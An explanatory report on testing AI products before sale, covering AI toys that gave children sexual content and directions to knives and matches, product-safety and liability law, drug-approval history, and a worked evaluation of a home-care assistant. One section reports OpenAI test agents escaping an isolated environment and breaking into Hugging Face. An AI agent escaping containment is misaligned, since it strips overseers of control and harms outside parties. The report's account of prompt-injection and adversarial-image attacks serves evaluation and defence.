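# Safety and robustness evaluation of AI products before market release

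## What does it mean to evaluate an AI product before it is sold?

Pre-market evaluation is the testing and review that a firm must complete before it sells a product or puts it into use. Lawyers also call it ex ante ("beforehand") evaluation, to distinguish it from lawsuits and recalls, which come after something has gone wrong. Governments have required it for medicines, aircraft and toys for decades. Some now also require it for AI products, including public chatbots and software that helps doctors read scans, and legislators elsewhere are debating whether to do the same. The rules differ in how much evidence a firm must provide and, above all, in who must be convinced by it.

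Kumma, a $99 teddy bear from the company FoloToy, talks to children through a built-in chatbot. In 2025 the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group that tests toys every year, found that the bear would talk about sex at length and tell users where to find knives and matches. FoloToy suspended sales for a time (Daily Voice, *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests*, 2026). The founder of the children's media group Common Sense Media has pointed out that most toys have to go through safety testing before they reach a shop, but that meaningful safeguards for the AI inside them are still missing. In *UK Government, Amazon and eBay Investigate AI Chatbot Toy Bunny*, Mortimer (2026) reported that at least 28 AI chatbot toys were on sale in Britain with no evidence of safety testing.

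Fifty-two British MPs and peers want AI teddies off the shelves until someone proves them safe, according to *UK Government Urged to Pull AI Teddies From Shelves* (Mortimer, 2026). A campaigner interviewed in *Amazon pulls AI toys over child safety concerns* (Giella, 2026) wants them "independently proven safe". To apply that standard to FoloToy's bear before it is sold, somebody still has to decide what the bear is for, which failures count, what test would reveal them and who reads the results.

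### Model, system and product

A model is a trained network that turns an input, such as a typed question, into an output, such as a reply. A system is a model together with the software, hardware and safeguards around it, such as the instructions that give it a character, filters on its inputs and outputs, and a microphone and speaker. A product is a system that a firm offers to buyers for a stated purpose. Kumma's model was OpenAI's GPT-4o, according to *AI Teddy Bear Toy Pulled After Giving Harmful Instructions to Children* (2025), an entry in the OECD's record of AI incidents. FoloToy built the system and sold the product, which makes it the provider, meaning the firm that develops an AI product, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name.

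The same model can be safe in one product and unsafe in another because harm depends on who uses it. When PIRG tested seven more AI toys in 2026, a stuffed panda from GoLabs explained step by step how to light a match, and added that it was important to do so safely. That answer would be fine for an adult with a gas stove but is hazardous for a four-year-old. To judge whether the reply is a failure, evaluators need to know the product's intended purpose, meaning the use, users and conditions the provider says it is meant for.

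Toys also show how easily safety can be neglected when one firm trains the model and another sells the product. Landymore reports in *Children's Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Meta and xAI bar children under 13 from their own chatbots, and Anthropic bars anyone under 18. PIRG's researchers signed up as outside developers. OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked them for little more than an email address and a credit card, while Anthropic asked how they meant to use the model and whether their product was for minors. The researchers built a simulated AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, in under 15 minutes each. OpenAI has maintained that the toymaker is responsible for keeping minors safe. A developer's tests of its chatbot for adults are therefore weak evidence that a toy built on its model is safe for children.

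A bad result for one version of a product does not show that the next version will also fail. In PIRG's 2026 tests, FoloToy's Kumma bear cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. Better filters, a different model, or both may explain the improvement. Outsiders cannot tell which, because OpenAI said it had blocked FoloToy after the 2025 scandal, yet FoloToy kept advertising access to OpenAI's GPT-5.1. For a result to be meaningful, an evaluator has to test the finished product and record exactly which model and safeguards it used.

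### Safety, robustness and security

A product is safe when it does not expose people to unacceptable risk in any use its provider intends or could foresee. Foreseeable use matters for toys. The European Union's new toy law, *Regulation (EU) 2025/2509 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025), requires risk to be judged "bearing in mind the behaviour of children" and defines risk as the probability of a hazard combined with the severity of the harm. The GoLabs panda was clearly unsafe because it gave researchers a ten-point list of places to look for knives in the house.

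Robustness is how well a product keeps working when inputs or conditions differ from those it was built on, whether by accident or because someone changed them deliberately. The filters in the panda and in a plastic bunny from Alilo became less reliable the longer a conversation went on. A tester who asked each toy one rude question and got a polite refusal might have passed both. TechSpot's *Amazon cracks down on AI toys after tests expose disturbing chatbot responses* (2026) observes that a child who talks to a toy for an hour is an ordinary customer.

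Security is protection against people who try to break into a product, take it over or get at its data. If a stranger could reach a toy bear's microphone over the internet, they could listen in on a child's bedroom even if the chatbot's replies were all appropriate. Privacy can also fail without an intruder. Ropet's robotic pet photographed a PIRG researcher while a mode that was supposed to prevent new photographs was on.

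Robustness and security overlap when someone chooses an input to make the product misbehave. Mortimer reported on a toy that repeated a tester's request for a child to jump off a balcony. Engineers call resistance to such inputs adversarial robustness, and testing for it requires people who deliberately try to provoke such failures.

Some defects make a product work poorly without making it dangerous. NBC News tested a talking rabbit, sold as an educational aid, that misspelled "apple" and "sunshine". Whether a pre-market check should catch such a defect depends on whether the law requires only that a product be safe or also that it do what it is sold to do.

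### A ladder of regimes

Regimes for checking products before sale run from weak to strong, according to who decides that a product may go on the market.

In the least demanding form of evaluation, a firm publishes test results and sells the product whatever they are. Miko, which makes a robot for children aged 5 to 10, told Giella that the robot outperforms leading general-purpose models on Miko's internal child-safety benchmarks. Miko chose the test, ran it and announced the score itself. The claim may well be true, and PIRG found improvements in the robot.

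The next form of evaluation is self-declaration, in which the provider checks its own product against legal requirements and formally declares that it complies. In the EU, most people know the result as the CE marking on the label. A toymaker that affixes the marking takes full legal responsibility for the claim, which gives an honest firm a reason to be careful and gives the authorities someone to pursue. However, self-declaration does not require anyone outside the firm to check the product. Alilo announced a "rigorous and detailed review" after its bunny failed PIRG's tests in 2025, and the bunny failed again in 2026. The announcement was a press statement without the legal weight of a declaration, but the episode illustrates what a firm can miss when it checks its own work.

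In certification, an independent body examines the product and issues a certificate. In the EU this body is called a notified body, because the member state that designates it notifies the European Commission and the other member states. A certificate covers only what the body examined. Miko's robot, for example, has a certificate named after COPPA, the US law on children's online privacy, and a parent would have to look up how far it covers what the robot says.

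Under approval regulation, a product may not be sold until an authority approves it, so silence or delay keeps it off the market. Amazon recently introduced a private version of this, requiring brands to get approval before they list AI toys. TechSpot reports that this puts the toys in the same screening tier as life jackets and car tyres. Approved toys need content filters, parental controls and a way for parents to delete a child's data. These are mostly features, though, and the toys that failed PIRG's tests also had filters. In some of its screened categories, Amazon also accepts extra liability insurance from the seller, where a public authority would normally want test results. A toymaker that Amazon turns away can also try another shop. eBay had not yet introduced the same requirement when Amazon did, according to Fairplay, one of the groups that had written to both companies.

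Licensing, the highest level, applies to the firm. An authority examines the firm's staff, procedures and record, and can withdraw its right to trade altogether. Aviation uses the top two levels. Regulators approve the design of an aircraft, and an airline needs its own certificate before it may carry passengers. Under an equivalent system for AI, a developer would need permission to build or sell any model of a certain kind, even if a particular model had done well in tests.

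On 1 January 2027, California will begin a four-year ban on the manufacture and sale of certain chatbot toys for children under 16. New York will begin a similar five-year ban on 22 February 2027 for toys meant for children aged 12 and younger. Under these bans, officials don't have to decide what makes a good test, because no result would allow a covered toy to be sold.

Review by officials is not necessarily stricter than a manufacturer's own testing. Officials with no agreed measure of a safe conversation may approve a talking toy bear that a conscientious manufacturer, working from a precise standard, would have held back.

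### How European product law divides the work

European product law separates what a product must achieve from how to measure it. Legislators write the first part, in general terms, as essential requirements. For toys, these are a general duty not to endanger anyone and particular requirements on matters such as flammability, chemicals and electrical properties. Two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, work out the technical detail. When the Commission publishes the reference of one of their standards in the EU's Official Journal, it becomes a harmonised standard in the full legal sense, and a manufacturer that follows it gains a presumption of conformity. The European Union's *Directive 2009/48/EC of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2009), the older toy law, limits this presumption to the requirements that the standard covers.

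Harmonised standards are voluntary. A firm may meet the essential requirements in some other way, but it must then show that it has. Conformity assessment is the procedure that shows a product meets the legal requirements for sale. A toymaker, for example, begins with a safety assessment, which lists the toy's hazards and estimates how much children will be exposed to them. If harmonised standards cover every relevant requirement and the toymaker has applied them in full, it may complete the conformity assessment itself, a route known as internal control. If the standards do not exist, or the toymaker has applied only part of them, a notified body must examine the toy.

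A gap in a standard can subject a product to a stricter form of assessment. The European Union (2025) lists EN 71-1, the main standard on the mechanical safety of toys, with a restriction. Certain clauses confer no presumption of conformity for wave rollers, which are ride-on toys that a seated child steers and propels with the feet. The maker of a wave roller therefore needs an outside examination, while the maker of a wooden train may not.

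The presumption does not prove that a product is safe. EU legislators acknowledge in the new toy regulation that some toys met all the particular requirements and still endangered children, so authorities may act against a toy even if it meets them all.

The familiar toy standards would cover whether Kumma's eyes come off and whether its fur burns. The new toy regulation, which applies in full from 1 August 2030, contains no particular requirement for conversation. Manufacturers of digitally connected toys should consider risks to mental health in the safety assessment, but the legislators refer them to the EU's AI Act for hazards that come from the AI itself. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls that law "product safety legislation at heart", and it has the same division of labour. Its heaviest duties fall on high-risk AI systems, which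 must pass conformity assessment before sale. Under the toy regulation, toys belong to this class when they have AI "as safety components" and require third-party assessment. It is not obvious that Kumma's chatbot, whose function is conversation, is a safety component.

Standards are the weak point in applying this method to AI. *AI and Product Safety Standards Under the EU AI Act* (Pouget and Zuhdi, 2024) compares the Act with an EU specification for HIV tests. The specification sets how many experiments the maker must run, whether laypeople or experts administer the test, and what thresholds the test must meet. The AI Act requires data with "appropriate statistical properties" and leaves the provider to judge what is appropriate until a standard defines it.

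### What comes after the sale

After a product is sold, firms monitor how it behaves and report serious incidents. Authorities can order a withdrawal, which stops stock that is still in the supply chain, or a recall, which retrieves products from customers. The boundary between checks before and after sale is less clear for AI products, because their makers can alter them remotely. *Leave the AI teddy bear in the cart this Black Friday* (Pendley, 2026) states in its summary, "The bear you buy in November may change by February." A pre-market evaluation describes the version that was tested, so the rules have to specify which later changes require a new evaluation.

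The table places four existing regimes on the ladder. Frontier models are general-purpose models among the most capable of their time.

| Regime | Rung | Who decides before sale or release |
|---|---|---|
| EU, high-risk AI systems | Self-declaration or certification, depending on the product | The provider, or a notified body |
| US, medical devices that use AI | Approval by an authority, with exemptions for many low-risk devices | The Food and Drug Administration |
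| China, chatbots open to the public | Close to approval: tests, then registration with the authorities | The internet regulator |
| US, frontier models | Published test results, with a voluntary government preview | Formally, the developer |

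## Why check before sale instead of relying on lawsuits and recalls?

Most products go on sale without anyone's permission. If one injures a customer, the customer can sue and the authorities can order a recall, so a firm that expects to be liable for injuries (legally required to pay for them) has a reason to prevent them. If liability always worked this way, there would be little need to test a talking toy bear before it went on sale.

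In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, argued that the choice between liability and safety regulation to control risk depends on four factors: whether firms or officials know more about the risk, whether a firm could pay for the harm it causes, whether its victims would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

### The four factors applied to AI

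Firms usually know their own products better than officials do, which favours liability because it lets each firm choose its precautions. An authority that cannot study every firm has to set one standard for all of them. Shavell's *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983) shows that the best single standard suits a firm of average risk, so safer firms spend too much on care and more dangerous ones too little. The EU's AI Act reduces this problem by sorting products into classes. As Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act*, the Act bans some uses, places heavy duties on high-risk systems, requires chatbots to disclose that they are machines, and leaves most other software alone.

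The seller of an AI product, however, may know little about its most important component. FoloToy, for example, did not train the AI model inside its bear. A laboratory that has tested fifty talking toys may understand how they fail better than a company making its first. Shavell's model also covers this case. If firms underestimate a danger that the regulator understands, liability leaves them less careful than they should be, and regulation can correct this.

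Victims can sue only if they know that a product harmed them and who made it. A job applicant may never learn that a faulty screening program rejected the application, and a parent may not hear what a toy said to their child. *Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building superintelligent AI, adds that fault is hard to assign when many parties contribute to a system whose workings nobody understands, and that lawsuits take years.

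Lawsuits are also expensive. In *Liability for Accidents* (2008), Shavell cites estimates that they cost a dollar or more in legal and other expenses for every dollar that victims receive. But those costs arise only after someone is harmed, whereas a review before sale costs money for every product, including harmless ones. AI products are numerous and change often, which is a reason not to review them all.

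Shavell concluded that liability is suitable for ordinary accidents but that serious hazards to health or the environment need regulation. AI products can fall into either category. The maker of a program that sorts holiday photographs can wait for complaints. Waiting is riskier with a program that reads cancer scans, because a patient may not discover for years that it missed a tumour, and may never discover why.

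### A firm that cannot pay

Suppose a company sells software that has a 1% chance each year of causing an accident costing 10 million euros. For 30,000 euros a year, the company could cut that chance to 0.5%. Expected harm (probability times damage) would fall from 100,000 euros a year to 50,000. The precaution saves 50,000 euros and costs 30,000, so it is worth taking.

Now suppose the company has only 1 million euros in assets. An accident would bankrupt it, and the victims would never receive the other 9 million. The company's own expected loss is 10,000 euros a year without the precaution and 5,000 with it. It would spend 30,000 euros to save 5,000, so it skips the precaution. Lawyers call such a firm judgment-proof because a court cannot make it pay more than it has.

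In Shavell's model, a firm that spends x on care has a probability p(x) of causing harm h. Society does best when x + p(x)h is as small as possible. The firm, however, minimises x + p(x) × q × min(h, y), where q is the probability that victims sue, y is the firm's assets, and min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. In the example, the precaution pays for itself only if q × min(h, y) is at least 6 million euros, since half a per cent of 6 million is 30,000. Even a rich company would skip it if victims sued only half the time.

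Courts can make up for victims who don't sue by awarding higher damages to those who do. If half of victims sue, doubling the damages restores the firm's incentive to prevent harm, as long as the firm can pay. Higher damages add no incentive if the original damages would already take everything the firm has.

Compulsory insurance might lead the company to take the precaution. An insurer covering the full 10 million euros would charge about 100,000 euros a year without the precaution and 50,000 with it, so the company would take it. The company would not buy such a policy voluntarily, because its own expected loss is only 10,000 euros. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), an analysis of frontier AI, concludes that the law has to require the cover. The same paper reports strong evidence from environmental cases that firms that cannot pay do behave this way. But the insurer has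 to find out whether the company has taken the precaution, and for an AI product that requires someone to evaluate the product.

Regulation can require the precaution whatever the firm's assets, but it may also require it where it costs more than the harm it prevents. If another company's worst accident would cost only 1 million euros, spending the same 30,000 euros prevents just 5,000 euros of expected harm. For this reason, Shavell favours combining regulation with liability in most cases. The required standard can then be lower than under regulation alone, because liability gives firms with more dangerous products a reason to exceed it. Liability adds nothing only when firms have so little to lose, or face so few lawsuits, that none would exceed the standard.

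### How the United States came to approve drugs

In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, an early antibacterial drug. Its chemist had dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. More than 100 people died, many of them children. The company had not tested the mixture for toxicity, and no law required it to. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) could seize the remaining bottles only because the label called the product an elixir, a word that implied it contained alcohol.

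Congress passed the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act the following year. Companies now had to send the FDA evidence that a new drug was safe, and the agency had at most 180 days to refuse it. If the FDA did nothing, the company could sell the drug, so the law did not yet require the agency's approval.

The next change began in 1959, when Senator Estes Kefauver opened hearings into high-priced new drugs that critics alleged did little good. Peltzman (1973) recounts in *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* that a new law was unlikely until the thalidomide disaster of 1961 and 1962, when European mothers who had taken the drug gave birth to babies with severe deformities. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the 1938 Act, but some American doctors had received it for experimental use, with little supervision.

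The 1962 amendments gave the FDA control over clinical trials and abolished its deadline for reviewing new drugs, so a company had to wait for the agency's approval before selling a drug. They also required proof that a drug worked. The thalidomide scandal helped get this requirement passed, although the scandal was about safety and the existing law had already kept the drug off the market.

### What the 1962 rules cost

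The economist Sam Peltzman tried to measure whether patients had gained. He counted new chemical entities, which are drugs with a single chemical formula that nobody had marketed before. An average of 41.5 a year reached the American market from 1951 to 1962, but only 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970.

To estimate how much of the fall was due to the law, Peltzman built a statistical model from the figures for 1948 to 1962. It predicted the number of new drugs from the volume of prescriptions, spending on doctors and the stock of drugs already available. He then ran the model forward as if the law had never changed. It predicted about 41 new drugs a year, so he attributed the entire fall to the amendments. He estimated that patients lost much more by missing out on good drugs than they saved by not buying ineffective ones. He put the net cost as equivalent to a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases,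 and his conclusion held when he used experts' ratings of drugs instead of the market's.

The fall in new drugs is hard to dispute, but its cause is less certain. Peltzman's model rests on 15 yearly observations and attributes the effects of everything else that changed after 1962 to the law. Thalidomide may have made companies more cautious even without the law. Peltzman's own comparison with Britain suggests a smaller effect. By 1966–71, American introductions had fallen by 54% relative to British ones, compared with 66% relative to his model's prediction. He thought the 54% figure was too low, because British firms also sold in America and might abandon a drug that could not repay the cost of American approval.

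His calculation also leaves out safety, which he studied separately. If the new rules prevented another thalidomide, the 5 to 10% does not include that benefit. The estimate is therefore better evidence about requiring proof that a product works than about requiring proof that it is safe.

Grabowski and Vernon, in *Consumer Protection Regulation in Ethical Drugs*, found that regulation had been a major factor in raising the cost and risk of developing drugs, and that innovation had become more concentrated in large multinational companies. *Peltzman Revisited* finds that when the FDA lowered the barriers to generic drugs (copies of existing medicines), more manufacturers entered the market and prices fell. This discouraged some innovation, but consumers gained more than they lost. The paper also finds that faster approval of vaccines in 2020 had enormous net benefits. Those vaccines still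 went through large clinical trials, so their success supports quick review but is little evidence for having no review.

Checking AI products before sale may or may not be worth the delay. A six-month wait matters more for software that its maker will replace within a year than for a drug that doctors will prescribe for decades. But a laboratory can ask a chatbot thousands of questions in an afternoon, while a drug trial has to wait for patients to recover or fall ill.

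### Two ways to be wrong

A regulator that checks products before sale can let a bad one through or hold a good one back. Critics have accused the FDA of both mistakes, and an essay from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, concedes there is no obvious way to decide which critics are right.

Officials have good reason to fear approving a harmful product more than delaying a useful one. Imagine a diagnostic program that would prevent 100 deaths a year and cause 10. Delaying it for a year would result in 90 more deaths overall. But if officials approve it, the 10 victims can be identified, and their families can appear on television and before Congress. Almost none of the families of the 100 people who die during a delay will know that the program could have saved them. The company knows what it is losing and will complain, but the public tends to discount companies' complaints about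 regulation.

An authority that hears only about the harm it failed to prevent will tend to ask for more evidence each time. Officials do not always hold products back for too long, however, as they may lack the staff to find a fault or face political pressure to help a domestic industry. A legislature can counter this bias by setting deadlines, as the 1938 Act did, or by requiring the authority to publish how long products wait.

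### The case for acting afterwards

Opponents of pre-market checks can make two arguments about software that drug companies never could about drugs. A chatbot's provider can replace a faulty version overnight for every customer at once, while a carmaker that finds a faulty brake has to bring every car back to a garage. Providers also change their products so often that a thorough review may describe a version nobody uses any more.

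Public use also reveals faults that testers did not think to look for, because millions of customers will hold longer and stranger conversations than any laboratory can plan. Shavell makes the related point that liability draws on what victims know about how they were harmed, while an authority that reviews products before sale has no victims to learn from.

Strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful, has a further advantage where technical standards are missing, as they often are for AI. Officials who approve products before sale have to decide what counts as safe enough, whereas a court applying strict liability in Shavell's model needs only to observe the harm. The firm has to work out for itself how much testing is worthwhile, and it can change its methods without waiting for a standards committee.

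Updates are easy to send, but these arguments assume that someone notices the fault and that the maker cares enough to fix it. Kumma improved after the 2025 scandal, but Alilo's bunny failed a second time.

### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the Product Liability Directive, makes lawsuits over AI easier to win. It counts software as a product and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

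Several of its rules help claimants prove a case against a complicated system. If a claim is plausible, a court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and if the manufacturer refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court must also presume that the product was defective, or that the defect caused the damage, if the claimant has shown that this is likely. The manufacturer can try to rebut these presumptions.

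Manufacturers also remain responsible for software after they sell it. They cannot avoid liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from an update they controlled or from their failure to supply an update needed for safety. The legal blog Product Law Perspective (2026) adds that a substantial modification or update may bring an older product under the new rules. The maker of a defective component can also be liable, which may include the developer of an AI model used in another company's toy.

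The Directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data. It does not compensate an applicant who loses a job because of a biased program, although other laws may. A manufacturer can also defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. If the liable company is insolvent, the Directive lets member states compensate its victims from a special scheme but does not require them to.

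Checks before sale make these lawsuits stronger. If a claimant shows that a product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage that occurred, the court presumes the product was defective. Passing the checks does not protect a manufacturer from liability for a defective product, unless complying with the law caused the defect. This combination of checks and liability is close to what Shavell recommended.

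### California's suit against OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November. He argues that OpenAI's practices are a public nuisance, and he wants a court to make the company change them and give up any profits they produced (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified, and that the company has since strengthened its safeguards.

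California's lawsuit against OpenAI shows how much an authority may have to find out after an incident. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports the state's allegations that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, then answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. No court has yet ruled on these claims. If AI products needed approval before sale, a company that withheld such information would have to wait to sell its product.

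The suit also seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If a court counted 80 incidents as one violation each, the penalties would total $200,000, a small sum for a company of OpenAI's size. The court could count violations differently, and an order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter far more than the penalties.

Yet a check before sale would not have prevented the break-in either, because it happened during a test. A rule that takes effect when a product goes on the market does not cover what a developer does with a model beforehand. This is one reason some proposals for frontier models would require approval at an earlier stage. Other states' lawsuits are closer to the usual case, in which the product is already in public use. Florida, for example, sued OpenAI in June over harm that the state attributes to such a product.

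### Harm that money cannot repair

Compensation works best when money can restore what the victim has lost, such as a burnt carpet. But a child who follows a toy's instructions to jump off a balcony may die before anyone updates the software. Under the EU's precautionary principle, which addresses such cases, authorities should not wait for proof when an action may cause severe harm and the science is uncertain.

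AI can also cause large-scale harm very quickly. A faulty batch of toys injures children one at a time, and early reports may prevent further injuries. A fault in a widely used model is present in every product built on it, and the updates that let a provider fix a problem overnight can spread a new one just as fast. The total damage might exceed the assets of even the largest company, which again raises the problem of firms that cannot pay. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which uses nuclear power as a precedent, notes that most earlier research on AI liability had ignored losses of this size. It considers only catastrophes that insurers could still cover.

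This reply is persuasive only for products that could do such harm. If a talking toy rabbit misspells "apple", a refund is enough. The reply also assumes that a test would find the fault. Giving the 1937 elixir to a few laboratory animals would have revealed the poison. But if a chatbot becomes dangerous only in the third hour of a conversation with a lonely teenager, testers will find the fault only if they think to try such a conversation.

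## What would the evaluation test?

Testers cannot try every conversation, photograph and software fault that a product will encounter, so they decide what to test in steps. They establish what the product is for and how people might misuse it, list the ways it could hurt someone, and turn each hazard into a measurable requirement. Then they test the product, fix what fails, test it again and document the results.

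An invented home-care assistant can show how this works, and all the figures given for it below are also invented. The assistant runs on a tablet and answers older people's questions about their medicines. It can read labels, recognise pills from photographs and order refills from a pharmacy. A large developer sells the provider the language model that writes the answers. A pharmacist reviews any order that the software flags as unusual.

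### Purpose and misuse

The assistant's intended purpose, as stated by the provider, is to answer questions in English or Spanish from adults living at home about medicines a doctor has already prescribed for them. It may not diagnose an illness, change a dose or order a new medicine. This statement determines much of the testing. If the intended purpose included children, the testers would need questions about children's doses.

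Utah is trying out a real product with a similar purpose. The state lets the company Doctronic use AI to renew prescriptions for 192 drugs, according to *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026). The *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) limits the software to medicines a clinician has already prescribed and excludes controlled substances. Before renewing a prescription, the software must verify the patient's identity, match it to a photograph of the label or bottle, and check a prescription database. If the database shows a newer prescription with a different dose, a clinician takes over.

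The provider has to plan for foreseeable misuse, which is often innocent. A user with a failing memory may order the same refill three times in a week, or a carer may photograph the wrong person's bottle. The provider also has to plan for deliberate misuse, such as a visitor using the tablet to obtain someone else's sleeping pills.

### From hazards to requirements

The provider can learn of possible hazards from pharmacists, carers and complaints about similar products. It then estimates how likely each hazard is and how bad the result would be. Estimating severity usually requires expert judgement. In *Vulnerability of Large Language Models to Prompt Injection When Providing Medical Advice* (Lee, Jun and colleagues, 2025), a study of medical chatbots, five clinicians agreed on how harmful each piece of bad advice would be. They rated the harm from needlessly recommending ginseng for diabetes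 as moderate, and the harm from recommending thalidomide in pregnancy as extremely high.

"The assistant must be safe" is too vague to test. The provider of the home-care assistant might set these requirements instead:

| Hazard | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Gives wrong advice about a medicine | At least 98% of answers correct overall, and 95% in every user group |
| Sounds sure of a wrong answer | Accuracy within 3 percentage points of stated confidence, at every level of confidence |
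| Misreads a label in a dim photograph | At least 95% of labels in poor photographs read correctly |
| Gives bad advice when a user repeats or rewords a question | All tries correct for at least 95% of questions |
| Orders the wrong medicine because of text planted in a message | No wrong order in 2,000 attempts |
| Refuses a reasonable request | At most 3% of reasonable requests refused |
| The pharmacist approves a wrong order | At least 90% of planted errors caught |

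The provider should not average these results into a single score. An assistant that gives excellent advice 99% of the time and recommends a lethal dose the other 1% would have a high average. For this reason, *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) leaves safety violations out of its overall score and treats them as separate limits.

### Accuracy, overall and by group

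Two pharmacists write the correct answers to 1,000 questions, and the assistant gets 96% right. It answers 98% of the 900 English questions correctly but only 78% of the 100 Spanish ones. A Spanish speaker is 11 times as likely as an English speaker to get a wrong answer, which hardly shows in the overall figure because only a tenth of the questions are in Spanish. The assistant fails both accuracy requirements.

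Safeguards can also vary by language. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (Suhas, Sherrill and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which attacks on chatbots succeeded 9% of the time in English and 69% of the time when the input mixed languages. Many bilingual people mix languages in ordinary speech, so the testers should include mixed-language questions even though the provider's statement of purpose mentions only English and Spanish.

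Testers also have to check the answer key. Rabanser and colleagues used a customer-service test in which other researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 tasks. When they kept only the other 26, the models' measured accuracy rose significantly. An error that raised the score would be worse for a medical product, because the assistant could pass by repeating the pharmacists' mistake in the answer key.

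### Does the assistant's confidence match its accuracy?

A product is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Of the answers it gives with 80% confidence, about 80% should be correct. To measure this, testers group answers by confidence, find the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each group, and average the gaps, weighting each gap by the size of its group. The result is the expected calibration error.

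Suppose the assistant gives 800 of its 1,000 answers with 99% confidence and gets 792 of them right, or 99%, so there is no gap between confidence and accuracy. It gives the other 200 with 95% confidence but gets only 168 right, or 84%, which is a gap of 11 percentage points. The expected calibration error is 0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 11 = 2.2 points. The requirement applies to every level of confidence because the average error can be this small even when the assistant is badly overconfident on one question in five.

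To decide which answers a pharmacist should check, testers measure discrimination as well as calibration. Discrimination is how well an assistant's confidence separates its correct answers from its wrong ones. One way to measure it is to pair each correct answer with each wrong one and count how often the correct answer has the higher confidence. An assistant that is right 96% of the time could state 96% confidence in every answer and be perfectly calibrated, but its confidence would not help the pharmacist pick out the wrong answers. Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration had improved noticeably in recent models. Discrimination had improved on the customer-service test but not on a test of general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse.

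### Poor photographs, broken connections and repeated questions

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained or tested on and the data it receives in use. The provider may have developed the label reader with sharp photographs, while its customers take dim, blurry ones in their kitchens. Testers can compare accuracy on both kinds of photograph. If the assistant reads 97% of labels correctly in sharp photographs and 88% in poor ones, it keeps 88/97, or about 91%, of its accuracy. It still fails, because it was required to read 95% of labels correctly in poor photographs.

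The software around the assistant can also go wrong. If the pharmacy's system accepts an order but the connection drops before it confirms, the assistant may order the medicine again. Testers can cause such faults on purpose, as Rabanser and colleagues did with 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. The models worked as agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by using other software. The researchers also changed data formats, reworded instructions and ran every task five times. Most of the models handled faults and new formats well, but some did much worse when the instructions were reworded. Newer models were much more accurate than older ones, but only slightly more reliable overall.

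Rabanser and colleagues measure consistency as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of attempts at a task that succeed. The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds half the time. A consistency score therefore means little unless accuracy is reported with it.

Another measure is how often the assistant succeeds on every one of several tries. If a tester asks the same question six times and gets five good answers, the assistant's single-try accuracy is 5/6, or 83%. But if the tester picks four of the six answers at random, the chance that all four are good is one in three, because only 5 of the 15 possible groups of four leave out the bad answer.

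*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar measure to 18 models. It used 136 puzzles that people find easy, such as counting the mugs in a picture, with four versions of each. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When a puzzle counted only if a model solved all four versions on each of four tries, their average fell to 85.8%. If every answer had an independent 97% chance of being right, only about 61% of puzzles would have counted. The errors must therefore be concentrated in particular puzzles, and testers can look for what those puzzles have in common. Across all 18 models, 73% of the wrong answers involved visual perception, which is a warning for anyone testing a product that reads labels.

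These results exaggerate how often the models fail at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept only questions that at least one model got wrong during development. They don't show how often a model would misread a pill bottle, so the provider needs its own test for that.

### How much can someone alter a picture?

A classifier is a model that sorts inputs into fixed categories, like the part of the assistant that identifies a pill from a photograph. An attacker can often fool an image classifier by altering a picture so slightly that people see no difference. A counterfeiter, for example, might want the assistant's app to recognise fake pills as genuine.

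To measure adversarial robustness, testers first decide which alterations to allow. A common rule lets each colour value in a picture, which runs from 0 to 255, change by up to 4 or 8. Robust accuracy is the share of pictures that the classifier gets right under the worst allowed change:

robust accuracy = (1/n) Σᵢ min over δ in S of 1[f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ]

Here n is the number of pictures, xᵢ is a picture, yᵢ is its correct label, f is the classifier, S is the set of allowed changes and δ is one of those changes. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the classifier is right and 0 if it is wrong. Because of the minimum, a picture counts as a failure if even one allowed change makes the classifier wrong.

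Testers can't try every change in S, so they use attacks that search for harmful ones. Suppose the pill classifier gets 95 of 100 unaltered pictures right and an attack fools it on 30 of those 95. Its measured robust accuracy is 65%, but a stronger attack might fool it more often, so the true figure could be lower. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) lists one classifier that scored 48.4% against a single attack and 42.4% against a standard set of attacks, with the same pictures and the same limit on changes.

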